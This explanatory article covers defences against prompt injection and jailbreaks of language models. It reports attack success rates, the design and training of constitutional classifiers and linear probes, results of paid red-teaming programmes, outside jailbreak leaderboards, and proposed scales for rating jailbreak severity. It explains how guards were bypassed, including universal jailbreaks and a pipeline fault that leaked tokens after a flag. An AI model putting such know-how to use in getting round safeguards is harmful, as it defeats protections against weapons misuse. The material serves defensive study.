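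Anthropic publishes success rates for its Claude models in system cards, the reports released with new models. Gray Swan, a security firm, provided several of the tests. The results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The results for Opus 4.6 and the coding result for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat. TechFeed reports the results of a newer benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

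| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no safeguards | 7.03% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | Joint benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Joint benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

Only the last two rows allow a direct comparison between models. On the joint benchmark, Opus 5 let through less than half as many attacks as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

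It is unclear how much of this progress comes from adversarial training. Professional testers attacked Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic had held out from training, which suggests that Anthropic trains on similar ones. But the published attack success rates are for whole models, and some include additional safeguards, which lowered the rate in the Opus 4.8 coding test from 7.03% to 2.09%.

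Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can send many emails or set up many web pages. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that the model consistently resists some attacks and remains vulnerable to others.

The joint benchmark uses a collection of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, so its low attack success rates may not hold against someone who designs an attack for Opus 5. Against Opus 4.8, single attempts by Gray Swan's adaptive attacker succeeded fourteen times as often as single attempts in the joint benchmark. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, but Gemini 2.5 also looked much safer against old attacks than against new ones.

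## Classifiers that guard language models

Adversarial training changes the model, but a developer can instead leave it unchanged and add a second model that reads the conversation and blocks forbidden content. Anthropic chose this approach after early experiments in which the protection from fine-tuning on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from prose to code. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's first such guard, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

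The guard mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues reason that an amateur would need many detailed answers to build a weapon and could not tell which ones were wrong. A single leaked answer would therefore matter much less than a method that works nearly every time. This reasoning applies less to an expert who lacks only one step.

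### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what the guard should block and allow. Anthropic used it to train the guard in four steps.

1. Write the rules. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include common medications and high-school chemistry.
2. Take a language model without training to refuse, and have it write questions on every topic, with harmful and harmless answers.
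3. Translate and rephrase these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. Have a language model invent further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. Add ordinary questions and answers written by contractors, and fine-tune two classifiers on the whole collection. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and the output classifier reads the model's answer.

The permitted topics help the classifiers learn the boundary between allowed and prohibited content, which limits unnecessary refusals. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data. The training includes attacks, as it did for Metzen and colleagues' hardened image detector, but most of the attacks here imitate known styles and are not found by searching against the current classifier.

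### Stopping an answer partway

Chat users see an answer appear a few words at a time, so a classifier that checked only the finished answer would act too late. The output classifier therefore estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The training labels apply only to complete answers, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

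λ·J_next + J(y, p₁) + J(y, p₂) + … + J(y, p_T),

where pₜ is the prediction after t tokens and J is the usual logarithmic loss. J_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. With weight λ, it keeps the classifier from drifting too far from a normal language model.

The prediction pₜ could simply be the current score sₜ. But suppose the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. The answer stops at the second token, and the low third score cannot undo that. The highest score so far (0.1, 0.9, 0.9) describes the outcome better. Training on it alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token contributes a gradient. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

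pₜ = (1 − ω)·sₜ + ω·max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### The prototype and the deployable version

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. The participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if another language model judged that it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

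None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to match the detail of the unguarded model's answers, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate.

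The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that much makes the defender's task much easier, but few customers would accept it. It also does not guarantee robustness, since informed attackers evaded the image detectors retested in 2021 even when those detectors rejected half of all ordinary images.

The second system was meant for real use. It covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, more permitted topics and new thresholds.

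| | Prototype | Deployable version |
|---|---|---|
| Topics blocked | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Attacks | People, over 3,000 estimated hours | 5,681 automated attempts |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Over 95% refused, against 14% without the guard |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% in total | 0.38 percentage points more than without the guard |
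| Extra compute | – | 23.7% |

The human testing therefore supports the prototype, not the deployable version that had the low refusal rate. The 5,681 attempts used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data, but they were a fixed collection. In every earlier case, defences looked better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. The researchers also chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak collection. If that collection included the held-out attempts, the 95% is slightly too favourable.

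The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of topics, the guard refused about 1.74% of traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight forbidden questions. Within about a week, four participants had got past the guard on all eight, and Anthropic reported that one of them used a universal jailbreak. This guard covered only chemical weapons and was a different version from the prototype in the paid programme, so the result does not show that the public could have broken the prototype.

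### Reading the question with the answer

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced several failures of the first design to its output classifier, which checked the answer without the question. Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the question.

The exchange classifier replaced the old pair of classifiers. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. It used about 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model now had to process the answers as well.

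To reduce the compute needed, they used two stages. A smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first classifier can be simple and oversensitive. Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the smaller one uses a third of a unit. If the smaller one passes on 10% of exchanges, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, less than half of what running the larger one on every exchange would use.

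The measured compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone. They note that OpenAI also uses a two-stage guard, but its first stage screens for dangerous topics such as biology, while the first stage of their own guard screens for jailbreak attempts.

### Linear probes

The final version replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's own activations. Metzen and colleagues had attached their detector to an image classifier in much the same way, though with a small convolutional network. The probe computes a score

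zₜ = W·ψₜ + b,

where ψₜ is a list of the model's activations at token t, taken from every layer, and W and b are learned. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the score into a probability of harm.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

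A single odd token can produce a high score, so training uses the average score over the last 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4. A score of 8 alone would mean a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average is −3.25, which means about 4%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

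The labels cause another difficulty. A harmful answer may open with sentences that would be equally at home in a harmless one, but the training label marks the whole answer as harmful. The loss at each position therefore gets a weight

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₖ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions k, and the constant τ was set to 1. The weights are largest where the probe is most convinced of harm.

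Take an answer with just two positions, whose averaged scores are −3 and 2. Their weights are 0.7% and 99.3%.

- If the answer is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.15. A plain average of the two losses would be 1.59, nearly all of it from the opening, and would push the probe to call the harmless opening harmful.
- If the answer is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.11, compared with 1.09 for a plain average. The probe pays more for a confident false alarm, which suits a system in which one alarm ends the answer.

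Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two models' scores worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so they probably made different mistakes. In contrast, a 2017 study by He and colleagues found that two neural detectors for adversarial images missed many of the same attacks.

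In the finished system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

### Comparing the four designs

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack all four designs, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. In the table below, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

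| Design | Relative cost | Serious failures | Queries by attackers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier uses the most compute of the four designs, over 40 times as much as the last one, and the older pair uses about 29 times as much as the last one. The last design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the traffic figure comes from a month-long trial on real conversations in December 2025.

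The 0.05% is more fairly compared with the 0.073% in the table, which makes the improvement modest. The paper compares it with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure was an increase over an unguarded model, measured on a different sample. The last design also refused slightly more than the two before it. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, but if fewer than one exchange in 2,000 is an attack, some of the flags must be false alarms.

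The failure rates are much less certain than the costs. The exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per query as the older pair, but its rate is based on only two failures. If the two designs were equally robust, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would occur by chance about one time in four. The same calculation for the last design gives about one in seven.

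The three newer designs together failed 8 times in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 times in 695,000 for the older two. If the newer designs were no better, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable only about 4% of the time. These results are reasonable evidence that reading the question with the answer helps, but they provide almost no evidence about which of the newer designs is the most robust.

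Even this calculation treats every query as an independent attempt, although one skilled person may send thousands of queries and find several failures. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two designs by replacing half of the questions, giving participants more information and shifting the rewards towards universal attacks.

In the reward programme, no single attack on the two-stage design drew answers to all the questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The last design withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks in the programme without a universal jailbreak, but this result also calls for caution because the two-stage design had looked secure by the same standard. The British and American governments'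 AI testing institutes and the non-profit FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but the paper doesn't give their results.

### Judging content and raising the attacker's cost

An image detector checks for tampering, so it should flag an altered picture of a dog and accept the original, even though both show the same dog. Anthropic's classifiers check content instead, so they should block a request for a weapon whether it is plainly worded or disguised, and allow a request for a cake recipe even if it is strangely worded.

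This helps the defender, because disguising an answer from the guard can spoil the instructions the attacker wants. An attacker who alters an image needs only a wrong label, so any change that produces one and passes the detector will do. Cunningham and colleagues measured the damage to a model's answers with two attacks that had worked against the older design. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the attacks worries them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that lower the score even less.

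The guards are also neural networks and have adversarial inputs. Attackers in these tests knew the general design but not the parameters, so the results do not show how the guards would perform against an attacker with full access. Tramèr's link between detection and classification does not show this either, because it requires a measure of distance between inputs, and there is no agreed measure for text.

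Nasr and colleagues' retest in October 2025 broke most of the 12 defences they examined, so a realistic developer expects some attacks to succeed and tries to make them require more effort. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a many-step project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as the most successful participant did, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which they were not in practice. In the first programme, over 30 reports contained a successful attack on the easiest of the ten questions, but only four did on the hardest. An attacker could also use another model to fill the gaps.

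An attacker's effort can also be measured in time. The participant who found the one serious failure of the last design spent 30 hours on it, less than a normal working week. The 1,736 hours spent by all participants better reflect how rare such finds were, but a determined group could put in either amount of time. Once an attacker has found a method, anyone who learns it can use it until the developer blocks it.

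Software errors can make an attack easier still. During the first programme, one reported attack seemed to succeed completely, but only because a fault in the surrounding system let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

### Outside tests in 2026

According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by combining more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert help, and running them against four leading models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field.

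| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The last two figures are lower limits, since the search ended without success. The search used only publicly known techniques, so new ones might still succeed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks also targeted whole systems, so the results do not show how much of the protection came from classifiers and how much from the models' training. They are still the strongest independent evidence in this case that good safeguards can raise the cost of an attack more than a hundredfold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that overall security depends greatly on the weakest models available, because an attacker refused by one model can turn to another.

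Gray Swan, the security firm that supplied several of the prompt-injection tests, has since published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in 54 models. In November 2026, a single attempt at chemical misuse had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra. Against Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. A persistent attacker would have a higher chance of success, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

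Developers have extended classifiers to cyberattacks, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart, because a criminal breaking into a computer system does much the same things as a security firm testing it at a client's request. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Its classifiers aim to block the first two. They also block many requests in the third group and some in the fourth, including legitimate security work, because Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold with a "safety margin", which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

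### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The wider margin followed a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government then restricted exports of the model, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and Techzine agreed because less capable models could find the same software flaws.

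Researchers who report jailbreaks face similar disagreements. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute how severe its findings are and don't guarantee that they will act on them.

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a five-level scale, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up ratings for how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it. Judges may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

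In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a similar draft for the whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four ratings, each from 0 to 3:

| Rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Close to a model without safeguards |
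| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant expert guidance | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two ratings concern severity, and the last two concern likelihood. Together they give an overall rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other ratings can move it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

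The scale's two ratings for ease reflect the attacker's effort, which a success rate leaves out. But assessors still have to estimate that effort, and the Forum's members have an interest in low ratings for their own products.

Both drafts measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but scanners now detect it, so the same jailbreak would rate zero. A jailbreak's rating can also fall when another developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, because unlocking the same abilities in a well-guarded model then gains the attacker less.

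The Forum's draft covers only cyberattacks, so it has no ratings yet for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first built its classifiers to block those jailbreaks.
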